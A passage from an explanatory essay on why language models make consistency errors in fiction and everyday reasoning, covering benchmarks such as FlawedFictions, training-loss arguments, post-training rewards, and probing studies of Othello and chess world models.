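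In stories by two Qwen models, the passages with errors had higher average *entropy*, a measure of how uncertain the model is about the next token. If the candidates have probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, the entropy is H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ, which is 0 when the model is certain and 1 when the probability is evenly split between two tokens. The average over the whole text was 1.07 for one model and 1.14 for the other. In the passages with errors it was 1.28 for both, an increase of 19% and 12%.

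Li, Guo and colleagues infer that the model "does not err unknowingly". Another explanation is that names, dates and numbers are hard to predict when they first appear and are also the details that stories most often contradict. A fairer test would compare the errors with equally specific passages that contain none. Entropy could still help decide which sentences to check first, even if it doesn't show whether the model has noticed a problem.

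### Why an early slip is hard to undo

A model that writes token by token cannot go back and change a word, and nothing in its input marks a detail as mistaken. Later passages may build on the mistake, or follow the correct detail in one place and the mistaken one in another.

Systems that write novels in chapters often pass notes from one chapter to the next instead of the full text, which can introduce more contradictions. In one of Wan and Chen's stories, Dr Vale says she was born in 1961. The running summary later puts her birth at "approximately 1963", and a late chapter gives the date as 6 February 1963. Wan and Chen's own system, NstAgent, keeps separate entries for characters, past events and unfinished plot threads, which prevented many such changes. But the system can also preserve a mistake. In a horror story by GPT-5.6 Luna, Bishop Armitage orders an exorcism in the opening chapter,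 and a later chapter calls him Bishop Haldane. The notes recorded the new name, and the name Armitage never appeared again.

NstAgent had the tools to prevent this. The model could reread earlier chapters, search them, and correct passages, but GPT-5.6 Luna almost never searched and averaged at most one correction per five stories. Without these tools, DeepSeek-V4-Flash's errors in 20,000-word stories rose from 8.4 to 9.8 per 10,000 words. DeepSeek-V4-Flash also rarely corrected anything, so the tools must have helped mostly by letting it look up facts before writing.

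A participant in the Harold thread suggested several rounds of editing, with prompts that describe the errors to look for. ConWriter does something similar after every scene. It compares the scene with a record of the story so far, rewrites the sentences that conflict, and updates the record only once the scene passes. When DeepSeek-V4-Flash wrote stories of at least 12,000 words, this halved the error rate from 0.66 to 0.33 per 10,000 words, or from about 16 detected errors in 20 stories to about 8. For the shortest stories, the rate fell from 1.07 to 0.13, where 0.13 represents a single error in 20 stories. The samples are tiny, but across three models and three lengths, the error rate was never higher with ConWriter than without it.

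Harold's story would be easy to revise, since nothing comes after the faulty sentence. Replacing a bishop's name throughout a novel is also easy. But if the murder can only be solved because the victim was nine rather than eight, someone has to rework the plot. Whether the fix is easy or hard, the reviser must first find the problem.

### Finding a contradiction on request

Ahuja, Sclar and Tsvetkov (2025), in *Finding Flawed Fictions*, tested this with plot holes planted in old fairy tales, myths and other short stories by human authors. Their program splits a story into three acts and lists the facts that the first act establishes. It picks one that matters moderately to the plot and has a language model rewrite the whole story as though that fact were false. It then joins the original first act to the rewritten second and third acts. For example, the first act might say that a prince is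 an only child, and his brother might appear in the third.

Models have difficulty rewriting a story around a changed fact, so at least three people checked each rewrite, and they accepted about 70%. The benchmark, FlawedFictions, contains 207 of these stories and 207 unaltered ones, with an average length of 731 words. A second set of 200 stories averages about 2,700 words.

A model must label each story as containing a contradiction or not. For a stricter score, it must also identify at least one sentence on each side of the contradiction. A model that labels every story free of contradictions gets about half of the answers right on both measures.

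| | Short stories: error or not | Short stories: with location | Long stories: error or not | Long stories: with location |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human readers | 0.76 | 0.68 | – | – |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.76 | 0.67 | 0.56 | 0.35 |
| o1 (medium effort) | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.61 | 0.53 |
| GPT-4o (asked to reason first) | 0.64 | 0.58 | 0.56 | 0.42 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.57 | 0.38 | 0.53 | 0.16 |
| Always "no error" | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.51 |

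The human readers were nine undergraduates studying English, who gave 150 answers in all, three for each of 50 stories. With that many answers, the margin of error is around seven percentage points, so Claude 3.5 Sonnet was roughly level with them on the short stories. On the longer ones, it was only slightly better than a program that never reports an error, and it did worse than that program when it also had to locate the conflict.

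The students mostly overlooked details, whereas the models often reported errors that weren't there. The models mistook a character's bluff for a contradiction, miscounted who was still alive, or marked magic in a fairy tale as an error. Claude 3.5 Sonnet flagged a contradiction when a character who "will not try any suit more than once" tried several suits. More reasoning didn't reliably help. OpenAI's o3-mini wrote over five times as much reasoning at its highest setting as at its lowest, but its score with location fell from 0.52 to 0.47. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score rose from 0.55 to 0.66 when it could reason at length.

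These models are now old. The closest thing to a 2026 result is Wan and Chen's test of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which found all 120 planted contradictions, including some where the conflicting statements were about 100,000 words apart. A weaker checker they tried earlier found 93% in stories of up to 20,000 words but only 53% in stories of 50,000 words or more. The planted statements were blunt and easy to spot, so the perfect score doesn't show that the model would catch subtle errors like Harold's.

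Wan and Chen also inserted 24 pairs of statements that were consistent with each other. DeepSeek-V4-Pro reported a contradiction of the type under test in 25% of these and raised some kind of alarm in 79%. Selectivity, adapted from the car-wash tests, is here the alarm rate on flawed passages minus the alarm rate on sound ones. It is about 0.98 − 0.25 = 0.73 counting only alarms of the right type, and 1.00 − 0.79 = 0.21 counting all alarms. The lower figure somewhat understates the model's selectivity, because many of the extra alarms were about a change of style that the inserted text did introduce. Still, false alarms are common enough that *Can LLM Agents Stick to the Script?* (2026) uses a second check to re-examine every reported conflict and drop those without clear support in the text.

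The second commenter on Harold's story was therefore right about the method. One correct answer about one flawed story is weak evidence of understanding if the program would have named an error in any story. To check, someone would have to give it a sound version of Harold's story, and nobody in the exchange reported doing so. But the best models in FlawedFictions did better than chance on an even mix of flawed and sound stories, and they could often locate both parts of the contradiction. They couldn't have done that just by inventing plausible errors, so they must have used some information about what was true in the story.

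### Summaries and retellings

A model can also introduce a contradiction into a story that had none. Ahuja and colleagues had several models summarise 200 fairy tales in about 1,000 words each, then used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to look for contradictions, with a second pass to verify its findings. This check flagged a contradiction in 31% of the originals and in at least 45% of each model's summaries. The models also retold 207 stories in a modern setting. The share flagged rose from 14% of the originals to 27% of the retellings by Claude 3.5 Haiku, the best of the models, and 53% of those by GPT-4o-mini, the worst.

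In one of the originals, a dragon is in a year-long sleep until his brothers wake him, and he then chases the prince. Claude 3.5 Haiku's summary leaves out the brothers, so the dragon chases the prince while asleep. The omission causes the error, since every event in the summary comes from the source. In some modern retellings, a horse talks to its owner and nobody is surprised. Whether that counts as a contradiction depends on what kind of modern world the reader assumes.

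The detector flagged 31% of published fairy tales, which suggests that it makes mistakes, although some of those tales may contain real plot holes. A more serious limitation is the lack of human-written summaries and adaptations for comparison. A person who has just read about the brothers might also forget that the reader of the summary hasn't. The results show that these models add apparent contradictions when they rewrite stories, but not that people would add fewer.

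### Judging a story without a hint

Someone had told ChatGPT that Harold's story contained an error. Readers normally get no such warning. In 1993, the psychologists Jason Albrecht and Edward O'Brien reported that readers immediately notice when a sentence contradicts an earlier part of a story, even if it fits the sentences just before it. Experiments of this type measure how long people take to read that sentence, since they tend to slow down when something doesn't fit.

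De Langis and colleagues adapted this method for language models. They used 25 pairs of stories like the two about Mary and her cheeseburger, with the same critical sentence in both versions. They took 18 of the pairs from Michelle Rizzella and O'Brien's 2024 study of human readers and wrote the other seven with help from Claude and feedback from psychologists.

All six models gave the critical sentence a lower probability in the contradictory version, which is loosely comparable to a reader slowing down. De Langis and colleagues then trained *probes*, simple classifiers that test whether a model's internal activations carry a given piece of information. At the end of the critical sentence, the probes distinguished the two versions with 80% to 96% accuracy, depending on the model. By the end of the story, accuracy had dropped to between 60% and 82%, and it was closest to chance for the smaller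 models.

The models did less well when asked directly. De Langis and colleagues had them rate each story's coherence from 1 to 7, using 30 variations of the prompt. Llama 3.1 70B did best, with an average of 6.5 for the coherent stories and 4.6 for the contradictory ones. For four of the six models the difference was less than one point, and Qwen2.5 7B's averages for the two versions were 6.63 and 6.61. A true-or-false question worked no better. Both kinds of question gave the models a hint by mentioning coherence. When the prompt asked only about the story's quality, no model's averages for the two versions differed by more than 0.4 points.

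Two of the six models could reason before answering, but this didn't reliably help. Qwen3 8B, for example, wrote that it was "a bit odd" for a character who goes for walks to also do other workouts. Both reasoning models had only about 8 billion parameters, and the other four models dated from 2024. The study included no commercial models because probing requires access to a model's internal activations. Its ratings are therefore poor evidence of how the strongest models of 2026 would judge the same stories.

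The weaker results at the end of the story don't necessarily mean that the models had lost information about the contradiction. A model can still use its activations from earlier words while processing later ones, and a probe that reads only the last token would miss anything stored at earlier tokens. But whatever the models retained, most made little use of it in their ratings.

It is also unclear what the probes detected. A third version of Mary's story still describes her as a strict vegetarian but explains that her friend Joan had overheard people talking about someone else. The cheeseburger is then surprising but not contradictory. Probes trained to distinguish this version from the contradictory one were right only 41% to 64% of the time, where guessing gives 50%, so they may have been responding largely to surprise. Surprise can affect human readers too, since earlier experiments found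 that such an explanation reduces the disruption without removing it.

De Langis and colleagues report one difference between models and people. The models' internal measures changed more when an event clashed with its setting, such as rain in the desert, than when someone acted out of character, such as a dog lover fleeing from a dog. This could mean that the models rely more on general knowledge about deserts than on the story's details about a character. People spent about the same time on the critical sentence in both types of story, averaging 1.97 and 1.91 seconds. However, those averages combine the sound and contradictory versions, so they don't show how much each type of contradiction slowed people down.

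We also can't infer from reading times how people would have rated the stories. Readers may slow down at a sentence without mentioning a problem, and many people in the 1992 study of contradictory paragraphs missed the conflict. To compare the models' ratings with human judgement, someone would have to ask people the same question about the same 25 pairs.

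## Why does training produce fluent text before sound reasoning about a situation?

During pretraining, a model's score depends only on the probability it gave to each token that a human writer actually put next. The score is called the *loss*, and lower is better. For a document of n tokens it is an average, which Cao and Vempala (2025), in *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction*, write in essentially this form:

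L = −(1/n) Σ log q(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

Here q(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁) is the probability the model assigned to token i given all the tokens before it. With natural logarithms, a token's loss is 0 if its probability was 1, about 0.7 if it was 0.5, and about 3 if it was 0.05. Training adjusts the model to minimize the average loss over all the training documents.

An example with invented numbers shows why training favours grammar. Suppose a person has written a 200-token story in which the world ends and nobody is left to remember the hero. Only two of its tokens depend on everyone being dead, such as a "nobody" where most stories would have "everybody". A model that tracks the situation gives each of these tokens a probability of 0.5, while a model that misses the point gives them 0.05, which adds ln(0.5/0.05) = 2.30 to its loss on each. A third model tracks the situation but has poor grammar. At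 every token it gives a fifth of its probability to words that can't grammatically come next, which adds −ln 0.8 = 0.22 to its loss each time. Over the whole story, poor grammar adds about 44.6 to the loss, compared with 4.6 for missing the point.

| Invented model | Extra cost per affected token | Tokens affected | Increase in average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misses that the world has ended | 2.30 | 2 | 0.023 |
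| Has poor grammar | 0.22 | 200 | 0.223 |

The grammatical weakness is minor at any one token but raises the average loss almost ten times as much, because it costs something everywhere.

The ratio depends on the numbers chosen. A model that was nearly certain of "everybody", and gave "nobody" a probability of 0.0001, would raise its average loss by 0.085 instead of 0.023. Because the loss is logarithmic, confident mistakes raise it sharply, and *When Mean CE Fails* (2026) reports that a small group of very badly predicted tokens can dominate the average. Training also still adjusts the model to make the two tokens more probable, even though they are few, and a collection of trillions of tokens contains many similar cases. The example shows only that better grammar is the quicker way to lower the loss at first, and that a low average is weak evidence that a model keeps track of situations.

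In pretraining, the text before each token also comes from the training documents, never from the model. So pretraining never evaluates a story that the model made up as it went along, like Harold's.

Veličković, Barbero and colleagues (2026) proved an extreme version of the averaging problem in *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong*. They studied transformers, the type of network behind most current language models, copying strings of zeros and ones. They showed that if a transformer copies some string with complete certainty however long it gets, there must be other long strings that it copies wrongly, with an average loss that approaches zero as the strings get longer. The training signal that would correct the mistake also approaches zero.

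In the experiments, the first string was all zeros and the second was the same except for a one at the end. A single changed digit has less and less effect on the network's output as the input grows, so the network eventually treats the second string like the first. It gets every digit right but the last, so its average accuracy is still nearly perfect. This happened in a small transformer trained only to copy and, with more noise, in Google's Gemma 3 4B. The proof concerns very long inputs, so it doesn't explain a mistake in a story as short as Harold's. But it does show that a near-perfect average doesn't guarantee that the one decisive token is right.

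### How much context does the next word need?

If most words are predictable from the few sentences before them, a model can get a low loss without using much of the rest of the text. Vakilian, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Short-Context Dominance*, measured how often a short excerpt is enough to predict the next token. They showed a model only the 32 tokens before a position in a document, then lengthened the excerpt until the model's top guess was the actual next token and was at least 20 percentage points more probable than the runner-up. The excerpt's length at that point is the *minimal context length*. They tested three open-weight models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on six kinds of document, including news articles, government reports and book chapters.

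In 75% to 80% of cases, the last 96 tokens (about 70 English words) were enough, even when the full text ran to thousands of tokens.

The figure covers only tokens that the model predicted correctly and confidently when it had the whole text, so it leaves out the hardest tokens, which may well include many that depend on the situation. Vakilian and colleagues also measured how much text the model needs to produce nearly the same probabilities for all possible next tokens as it would with the full text. This measure includes tokens the model got wrong. By a loose standard of similarity, short excerpts still usually sufficed, though less often. By a strict standard, the lengths needed were spread much more evenly, and many positions needed almost the entire document. So nearby text usually settles the model's best guess, but the rest of the document still affects which other tokens are plausible.

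Distance in the text helps explain some of the contradictions in long stories, but not the errors about Harold and the car wash. In both cases, everything the model needed was nearby, but it failed to make an inference. Minimal context length doesn't measure how often the next word depends on such an inference, so the figure of two tokens in 200 is still a guess.

In *Coherence boosting*, Whitammer, Wang and Jojic (2021) had already traced the bias towards nearby words to the way training uses text. The training program cuts documents into long pieces and scores the model's predictions at every position, from the first token up to the maximum length. The same parameters therefore have to predict from short and long contexts, and every length counts equally. When the model later writes a text, it has the whole context available, but its training was never specialised for that.

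Researchers tried running the model twice, once with the full text and once with only the last few tokens, and favouring words that were more likely with the full text. In one dialogue, a speaker introduces herself as Natasha, is later asked her name, and begins to reply "My name is". Given the full dialogue, the chat model DialoGPT assigned a probability of 1.9% to "Alex" and 1.7% to "Natasha" as the next word. Given only the last part, it assigned 0.0042% to "Natasha". The researchers multiplied the full-text probability raised to the power 1.5 by the short-text probability raised to the power −0.5, then rescaled the results to add up to one. This raised "Natasha" to 20.5% and "Alex" to 2.2%.

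They also used LAMBADA, a test in which the model guesses the last word of a passage. People can do this reliably after reading the whole passage, but not from the last sentence alone. With no further training, the correction raised a 350-million-parameter GPT-2's accuracy from 57.3% to 73.5%. Larger models needed less correction. The best exponent for the short-text probability went from −0.6 for the smallest GPT-2 to −0.2 for the largest GPT-3, which suggests that scale had already removed part of the bias.

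Some of this bias remained in later models. Vakilian and colleagues corrected for it more selectively, only at positions where the full text substantially changed the model's predictions. This improved average scores for every model they tried on three sets of questions about long texts. Qwen2-7B, for example, went from 33.6 to 38.5 on questions about stories, on a scale where 100 means the answer contains exactly the right words. These models are small and date from 2024 or earlier, so the results don't show how large the bias is in the best models of 2026.

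The average loss is also a poor guide to how well a model uses a long text. *Cracks in the Foundation* (2026) found only a slight correlation between the two, even when the loss came from further training on long documents. *Token Weighting for Long-Range Language Modeling* (2025) proposes changing the loss so that some tokens count more than others.

### In what order do models learn?

If grammar lowers the loss fastest, models should learn it first. *When Do You Need Billions of Words of Pretraining Data?* (Zhang, Warstadt and colleagues, 2020) compared versions of RoBERTa trained on 1 million to about 30 billion words. RoBERTa is an older kind of model that fills in missing words instead of continuing a text. Judging by probes of its internal activations, about 90% of the possible improvement in syntax came within the first 10 million words. Improvement on features of meaning, such as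 who did what to whom, took somewhat longer but had mostly levelled off by 100 million words.

Models needed far more text to learn common sense. Zhang and colleagues tested it with Winograd sentences, such as "The trophy doesn't fit into the brown suitcase because it is too large", where the reader must work out what "it" refers to. Scores rose substantially only as the training text grew from 1 billion to 30 billion words. The exact figure means little because it comes from a single, notoriously noisy test, but scores on five broader tests of language understanding also mostly improved fastest after the first billion words.

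Newer evidence comes from OLMo 2, a family of models whose developers published copies saved at many points during training. In *Left-right asymmetry in predicting brain activity from LLMs' representations*, Bonnasse-Gahot and Pallier (2026) had ten copies of the 7-billion-parameter version continue openings like "Once upon" and "Alice was", and used another model to check whether each sentence was acceptable English. Well-formed prose appeared between 5 billion and 13 billion tokens into the main stage of pretraining, which ran to roughly 4 trillion. Scores on everyday reasoning, science questions and school mathematics kept rising long after that.

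*Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models* (Kouwenhoven, van der Meer and van Duijn, 2026) tested the same model on grammar and false beliefs during training. The grammar test, BLiMP, consists of pairs of nearly identical sentences, and the model should assign the grammatical one a higher probability. The model passed 80% within 25 billion tokens and never fell back. In a typical false-belief story, Ed leaves his keys in the hall and Seana moves them to the study, either while Ed watches or without him seeing. The model then has to complete a sentence about where Ed thinks the keys are or where he goes to get them. Its performance on this test needed at least 300 billion tokens to settle above chance and fluctuated throughout.

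Even "above chance" flatters the model. By the end of pretraining, the 7-billion-parameter version got 57% of all the questions right, where guessing gives 50%, and it did much better when Ed had seen the move than when he hadn't. Selectivity, the measure from the car-wash tests, makes this easier to judge. Here it is how much more often a model picks the original place when Ed missed the move than when he saw it, which equals the two accuracies added together minus one. Calculated from the accuracies of Kouwenhoven and colleagues, it comes to:

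| OLMo 2 version | Wording | Correct, Ed missed the move | Correct, Ed saw the move | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters | "thinks" | 0.29 | 0.75 | 0.04 |
| | "goes to get" | 0.25 | 0.77 | 0.02 |
| 7 billion | "thinks" | 0.56 | 0.69 | 0.25 |
| | "goes to get" | 0.04 | 1.00 | 0.04 |
| 13 billion | "thinks" | 0.94 | 0.19 | 0.13 |
| | "goes to get" | 0.54 | 0.90 | 0.44 |
| 32 billion | "thinks" | 0.98 | 0.35 | 0.33 |
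| | "goes to get" | 0.83 | 0.75 | 0.58 |

The largest version correctly answered 98% of the false-belief questions with "thinks", better than the 83% that people scored on false-belief questions overall. But it also tended to wrongly pick the original place when Ed had watched the keys being moved. Kouwenhoven and colleagues attribute this to the word "thinks". People often write "Ed thinks" when Ed is wrong, and the models seem to have learned that association strongly enough to override what happened in the story. To test this, the researchers extracted the difference in internal activations between the two wordings in a post-trained 7-billion-parameter version, then added or subtracted it while the model read a question. The answers mostly shifted as expected.

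They conclude that larger models do better on false beliefs and worse on true ones. But selectivity, averaged over the two wordings, rises with every step in size, from 0.03 to 0.46. So the larger models did take more account of what Ed had seen, though much less than their best scores suggest.

Milestones on different tests are hard to compare because choosing the better of two short sentences may simply be easier than following a story, whatever kind of ability each test measures. Models also don't always learn language first. Bonnasse-Gahot and Pallier found that the model learned to recognise correctly matched brackets, a skill unrelated to English, before it learned grammar. Still, the general order has appeared in several model families. For instance, *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* (2026) reports that Pythia and OLMo 3 models learned word forms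 and syntax before their representations of meaning became stable.

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning*, avoid the problem of unequal tests by looking at the loss of individual tokens. The average loss falls smoothly during training, but they found that the loss of a single token in its context usually stays high for a while, drops quickly, and then levels off. They describe this with an S-shaped curve:

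ℓ(t) ≈ ℓ_after + Δ · [1 − σ(λ(t − τ))]

Here t is the point in training, Δ is the size of the drop, λ is its steepness, and σ is a function that rises from 0 to 1. The *learning time*, τ, is the midpoint of the drop. In a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on 300 billion tokens, the drops had similar shapes but happened at very different times. They happened earlier for common tokens than for rare ones, and earlier for ordinary web text and books than for explicit reasoning and code. Learning time also rose steadily with the amount of preceding text needed to predict a token.

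Wang and colleagues suggest that fluency comes first because predicting a token may require several regularities, and the token's loss drops only once the model has learned the slowest of them. To predict "nobody" at the end of a story about a doomed world, a model needs English grammar, the conventions of stories and the fact that the dead remember nothing, and it must connect that fact to the plot. With grammar alone, it could predict "everybody", which fits the sentence but not the story. This explanation is a theoretical sketch, and the experiments measured learning times without separating the regularities behind each token. The order also depends partly on the training material. When the researchers used more of the samples whose tokens were about to be learned, the loss on held-out text fell 11% faster.

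The order in which a model learns skills explains why a half-trained model writes well and reasons badly, but it is a weaker explanation for a finished model. OLMo 2's false-belief results settled above chance at 300 billion tokens. It was trained on more than ten times that many, and its 7-billion-parameter version still did poorly. The commercial chatbots that recommended walking had also been through post-training. Either some of the necessary regularities are too rare for even this much text to teach, or the model has learned them and something else keeps them from affecting the answer.

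### What next-token prediction can achieve in principle

Cao and Vempala proved that, under certain conditions, predicting one token at a time can teach more than local patterns. Their proof uses a *distinguisher*, a program that reads the beginning of a document and the next k tokens, then outputs yes or no, for example to indicate whether the passage breaks some rule. Its *advantage* is how much more often it outputs yes for a model's continuations than for the real ones, averaged over all positions in the training documents.

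The theorem concerns recurrent neural networks, which read a text one token at a time and carry a memory forward. For any window of k tokens, any limit on the distinguisher's size and running time, and any small number ε, there is a network size at which minimising the next-token loss ensures that no distinguisher within those limits has an advantage greater than ε. The required size is at most proportional to k²(ℓ + k)/ε⁴, where ℓ is the distinguisher's size limit, and it doesn't depend on the length of the document.

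The proof shows that any flaw a distinguisher can detect can be used to reduce the loss. Suppose a distinguisher has an advantage of α over some model. A slightly larger network can contain both the model and the distinguisher, and make the continuations that the distinguisher flags less probable. Cao and Vempala show that this lowers the average loss by at least α²/4k. So if a slightly larger network can't achieve a noticeably lower loss, no such distinguisher exists. If a small enough network could detect text that mentions survivors in a world that has none, minimising the loss would limit how often that error occurs, even if no one had thought to test for it.

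This is a strong reason not to blame the next-token objective alone, because a model that fully minimised it would make few detectable errors of this kind. But real training differs from the theorem's setting. Most current chatbots use transformers, which are a different architecture from the one in the theorem. The theorem also assumes that training finds the lowest loss possible for a network of the given size, which the usual methods don't guarantee, and it doesn't establish how much text this would take.

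Even a very small remaining loss can matter. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a distinguisher detects an error in 1% more of a model's 200-token passages than of human ones. Correcting the error is guaranteed to reduce the loss by only 0.01²/(4 × 200), or about one ten-millionth per token. The real reduction could be larger, but training that stops slightly short of the minimum may leave such an error in place. Halving ε to detect rarer errors multiplies the bound on network size by 16. Because the advantage is an average over all positions, a model can also be wrong every time at one rare kind of position and still satisfy the theorem.

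The network's running time may also grow exponentially with k. Cao and Vempala give the example of a text that begins "The prime factors of 49990139543 are". Checking a proposed answer is easy, but finding one is believed to be impractical for much larger numbers, even for a network that has learned the rule perfectly. The car wash scenario needs no heavy calculation, so running time matters more for long chains of deduction.

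The guarantee also covers only continuations of texts like those in the training data, and the standard is human writing, including its mistakes. People rarely write down that a car has to be at the car wash, so a model could imitate their documents almost perfectly and still have had little training on the question. The copying result of Veličković and colleagues is compatible with the guarantee because it concerns particular strings that may rarely occur, while the theorem averages over the whole collection of texts.

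### Scoring whole answers

Post-training gradually changes what the score measures. It often starts with *supervised fine-tuning*, in which the model learns from sample answers and the loss is still an average over tokens. Later stages judge complete answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a second model, the *reward model*, learns from people's comparisons of answers and gives each new answer a single score. In reinforcement learning with *verifiable rewards*, a program checks the result, for example whether a sum is right or code runs.

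For a prompt x, the aim is now to maximise the expected reward, E[R(x, y)], where y is an answer the model has written itself. Training makes all the tokens of an above-average answer more probable and all the tokens of a below-average one less probable. Suppose a 100-token answer to the car-wash question gets a reward of 1 for "drive" and 0 for "walk". An answer that says "walk" gets no reward, however good its grammar. In pretraining, the same mistake might have affected only one token's share of the average loss. The model is also scored on mistakes in its own writing, which never happened in pretraining.

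This can narrow the gap, and *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (2025) credits intensive post-training with the marked improvement in recent models' reasoning. But post-training most directly improves what the reward tests. Cao and Vempala describe reward models as a kind of distinguisher. Their theorem covers every distinguisher up to a certain size without anyone having to name it, whereas in post-training someone has to choose or train one. This is easier for arithmetic, where a program can check a sum, than for a scenario, where no simple program can check whether anybody is left to remember a goose.

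Human judgement is an imperfect substitute because people also overlook hidden constraints and contradictions. A reward model trained on hurried comparisons could give high scores to pleasant answers that miss the point, and training on those scores would make such answers more common.

Reinforcement learning also needs a good answer to reward. Suppose a model chooses "drive" in 1% of its attempts and training samples eight answers per question. At least one of the eight will be right only about 8% of the time (1 − 0.99⁸). The other 92% of the time, all eight earn the same zero, so training doesn't push the model towards "drive". Many of the models in Wunderlich's test never chose "drive". Such a model would have to improve through related questions that it sometimes gets right, or through sample answers written by someone else.

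Kouwenhoven and colleagues provide some direct evidence on what post-training changes by comparing 17 models, many in several versions, on the stories about moved objects. Versions trained to follow instructions did better overall than those with pretraining alone, and they partly overcame the difficulty with false beliefs when the question didn't contain "thinks". Versions trained to reason also did better overall, but they had more difficulty with those false-belief questions and did worse when the character had seen the move. In the largest OLMo 2 model, post-training clearly harmed performance on true beliefs.

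The comparison can't show which reward caused which change, since each version had been through several stages of training. The versions trained to reason came from only two model families, and they had to answer without writing out any reasoning first, because the researchers compared the probabilities of two fixed endings.

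## Does the model know the fact it overlooks?

A language model that recommends walking to the car wash could lack the fact that the car has to be there, or have it and not use it. People can make the same mistake for either reason. A visitor who had never heard of a car wash might walk the whole way. Someone who sets off on foot and turns back at the corner already knew that the car had to come too, but didn't use that knowledge when deciding to walk.

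The two explanations make different predictions. If the model lacks the fact, it should also fail when asked about it directly, its activations should not contain it, and rewording the request should help little. If the model has the fact but something else determines its answer, it should answer a direct question correctly, a probe of its activations should find the fact, and a small change to the prompt or the network may correct the error. *Playing Dumb* (Jiao, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) sets out much the same two hypotheses for a chess program that makes beginners' mistakes.

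To avoid the mistake in Harold's story, ChatGPT needed to know the general fact that the dead remember nothing, and it needed some record that everybody in this story is dead. Such a record is part of what psychologists call a situation model. Anyone can test whether ChatGPT knows the general fact by asking it. The record of the situation is harder to examine, and researchers have mostly studied it with board games.

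### A chess game with illegal moves

Marcello's complaint in *On Board Vision, Hollow Words, and the End of the World* was about the record of the situation. He called the output of language models "hollow words which aren't backed by any picture of the world", except where the models can borrow a picture from patterns in their training text. Besides Harold, his evidence was a chess game. He gave ChatGPT the names of Garry Kasparov and Hikaru Nakamura and each side's first move, and it wrote out the rest of the game in chess notation. The opening looked normal. On move 10, Black put a bishop where a pawn could take it for nothing, and both sides ignored the threat. On move 14, Black illegally advanced the pawn that shielded its king from a white bishop. Marcello concluded that ChatGPT had memorised part of an opening and couldn't see the position.

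Some readers thought the test unfair. ChatGPT had only a list of moves, so it was playing blindfold, and one commenter said blindfold chess at a second per move is extremely hard for people. Another replied that professionals can play at about that speed, and was willing to bet that even a version of GPT-3 with heavy extra training on chess couldn't finish a game of any length without making an illegal move.

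The bet soon looked bad, because later in 2023 OpenAI released GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct, which continues a text instead of holding a conversation. Carlini reported in *chess llm* that it could beat him, while GPT-4 couldn't get through a game with him without a few illegal moves. A late comment under Marcello's post puts the model's Elo rating, the standard measure of chess strength, at about 1800, which is good club level, and reports about 5 illegal moves in 8,205. *Debunking the Chessboard*, which covers hundreds of games with varied prompts and opponents, reports a similar rating but illegal moves in 16% of games. If the model makes 40 moves per game, that is about one illegal move in 230. The two counts differ quite a lot, but nearly every move was legal in both.

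Oddly, GPT-4 did worse, though it is the more capable model in most respects. Willison (2024) describes a theory from the blogger Dynomight that the chat format lowers the quality of play. After a lot of work on the prompt, Dynomight got GPT-4o to play almost as well as the older model. One of the two most effective changes was to include three examples of a position and a good reply. *Chess as a case study in hidden capabilities in ChatGPT* had already reported that ChatGPT could play if prompted correctly. Illegal moves in one format are therefore weak evidence that a model can't follow a game.

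*LLM CHESS* (2025) gave models a list of the legal moves, though, because they still couldn't play consistently without one. Even legal play doesn't answer Marcello's question, because a model might produce it by keeping track of the pieces or by drawing on an enormous stock of patterns about which move tends to follow which.

### Finding the board inside the model

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, looked directly for a representation of the board inside a model trained on Othello. In Othello, each move must trap some of the opponent's discs between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. The researchers trained a small transformer on 20 million random legal games, each written as a list of the squares played. Nothing in the training data described the board or the rules. The model's top prediction was an illegal move 93% of the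 time before training and 0.01% of the time after. Another copy, trained without any games that began with one particular opening move, still erred only 0.02% of the time, so it can't simply have memorised the sequences.

The researchers then trained probes to label each square as empty, black or white from the model's activations. The best probes mislabeled 1.7% of squares, compared with about 26% for the same kind of probe on a network with random parameters.

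These probes were small neural networks. Linear probes, which only take a weighted sum of the activations, were wrong on more than 20% of squares. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) showed that this was because the model records a disc as belonging to the player whose turn it is or to the opponent, so a black disc is "mine" on one turn and "yours" on the next. A linear probe trained to detect colour can't account for this switch, but one trained to detect "mine" and "yours" works well.

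To find out whether the model uses this board, Li, Hopkins and colleagues changed its activations until the probe decoded a different disc on one square. They then let the computation continue and compared the model's predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. The predictions averaged 0.12 errors per position, counting both legal moves missed and illegal moves included, compared with 2.68 for the original predictions. The edits worked even for boards that no legal game could produce. Because the model had never seen such boards, this result is the best evidence that the representation drives the output.

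Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, did the same for chess, using 16 million games people had played online. A model with 50 million parameters, tiny by current standards, learned to predict the next character of a game record and made legal moves 99.8% of the time. By the tenth turn, none of 100 sampled games matched any game in the training data. A linear probe identified the contents of 99.6% of squares from the model's activations, compared with 74.7% for a network with random parameters. When Karvonen erased a piece from the model's internal representation of the board but left the written moves unchanged, 92% of the model's next moves were legal on a board without that piece. Without the edit, only 40.5% were, mostly because the model still moved that piece.

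Training on sequences alone can produce something that works like a picture of the Othello board, so the general claim that nothing lies behind a language model's words is wrong. The picture's accuracy depends heavily on the training data. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven kinds of language model on Othello. On the full set of random games, fewer than 0.1% of single moves were illegal. When the models had to produce two moves in a row, the error rate rose to between 2.8% and 6.2%. With the smaller collection of championship games, it was over 20%.

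*Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024) tested Li, Hopkins and colleagues' models by diverting games from the moves the model predicted. The model trained on random games continued these games almost perfectly. The one trained on championship games failed immediately, even though it had predicted ordinary games fairly well.

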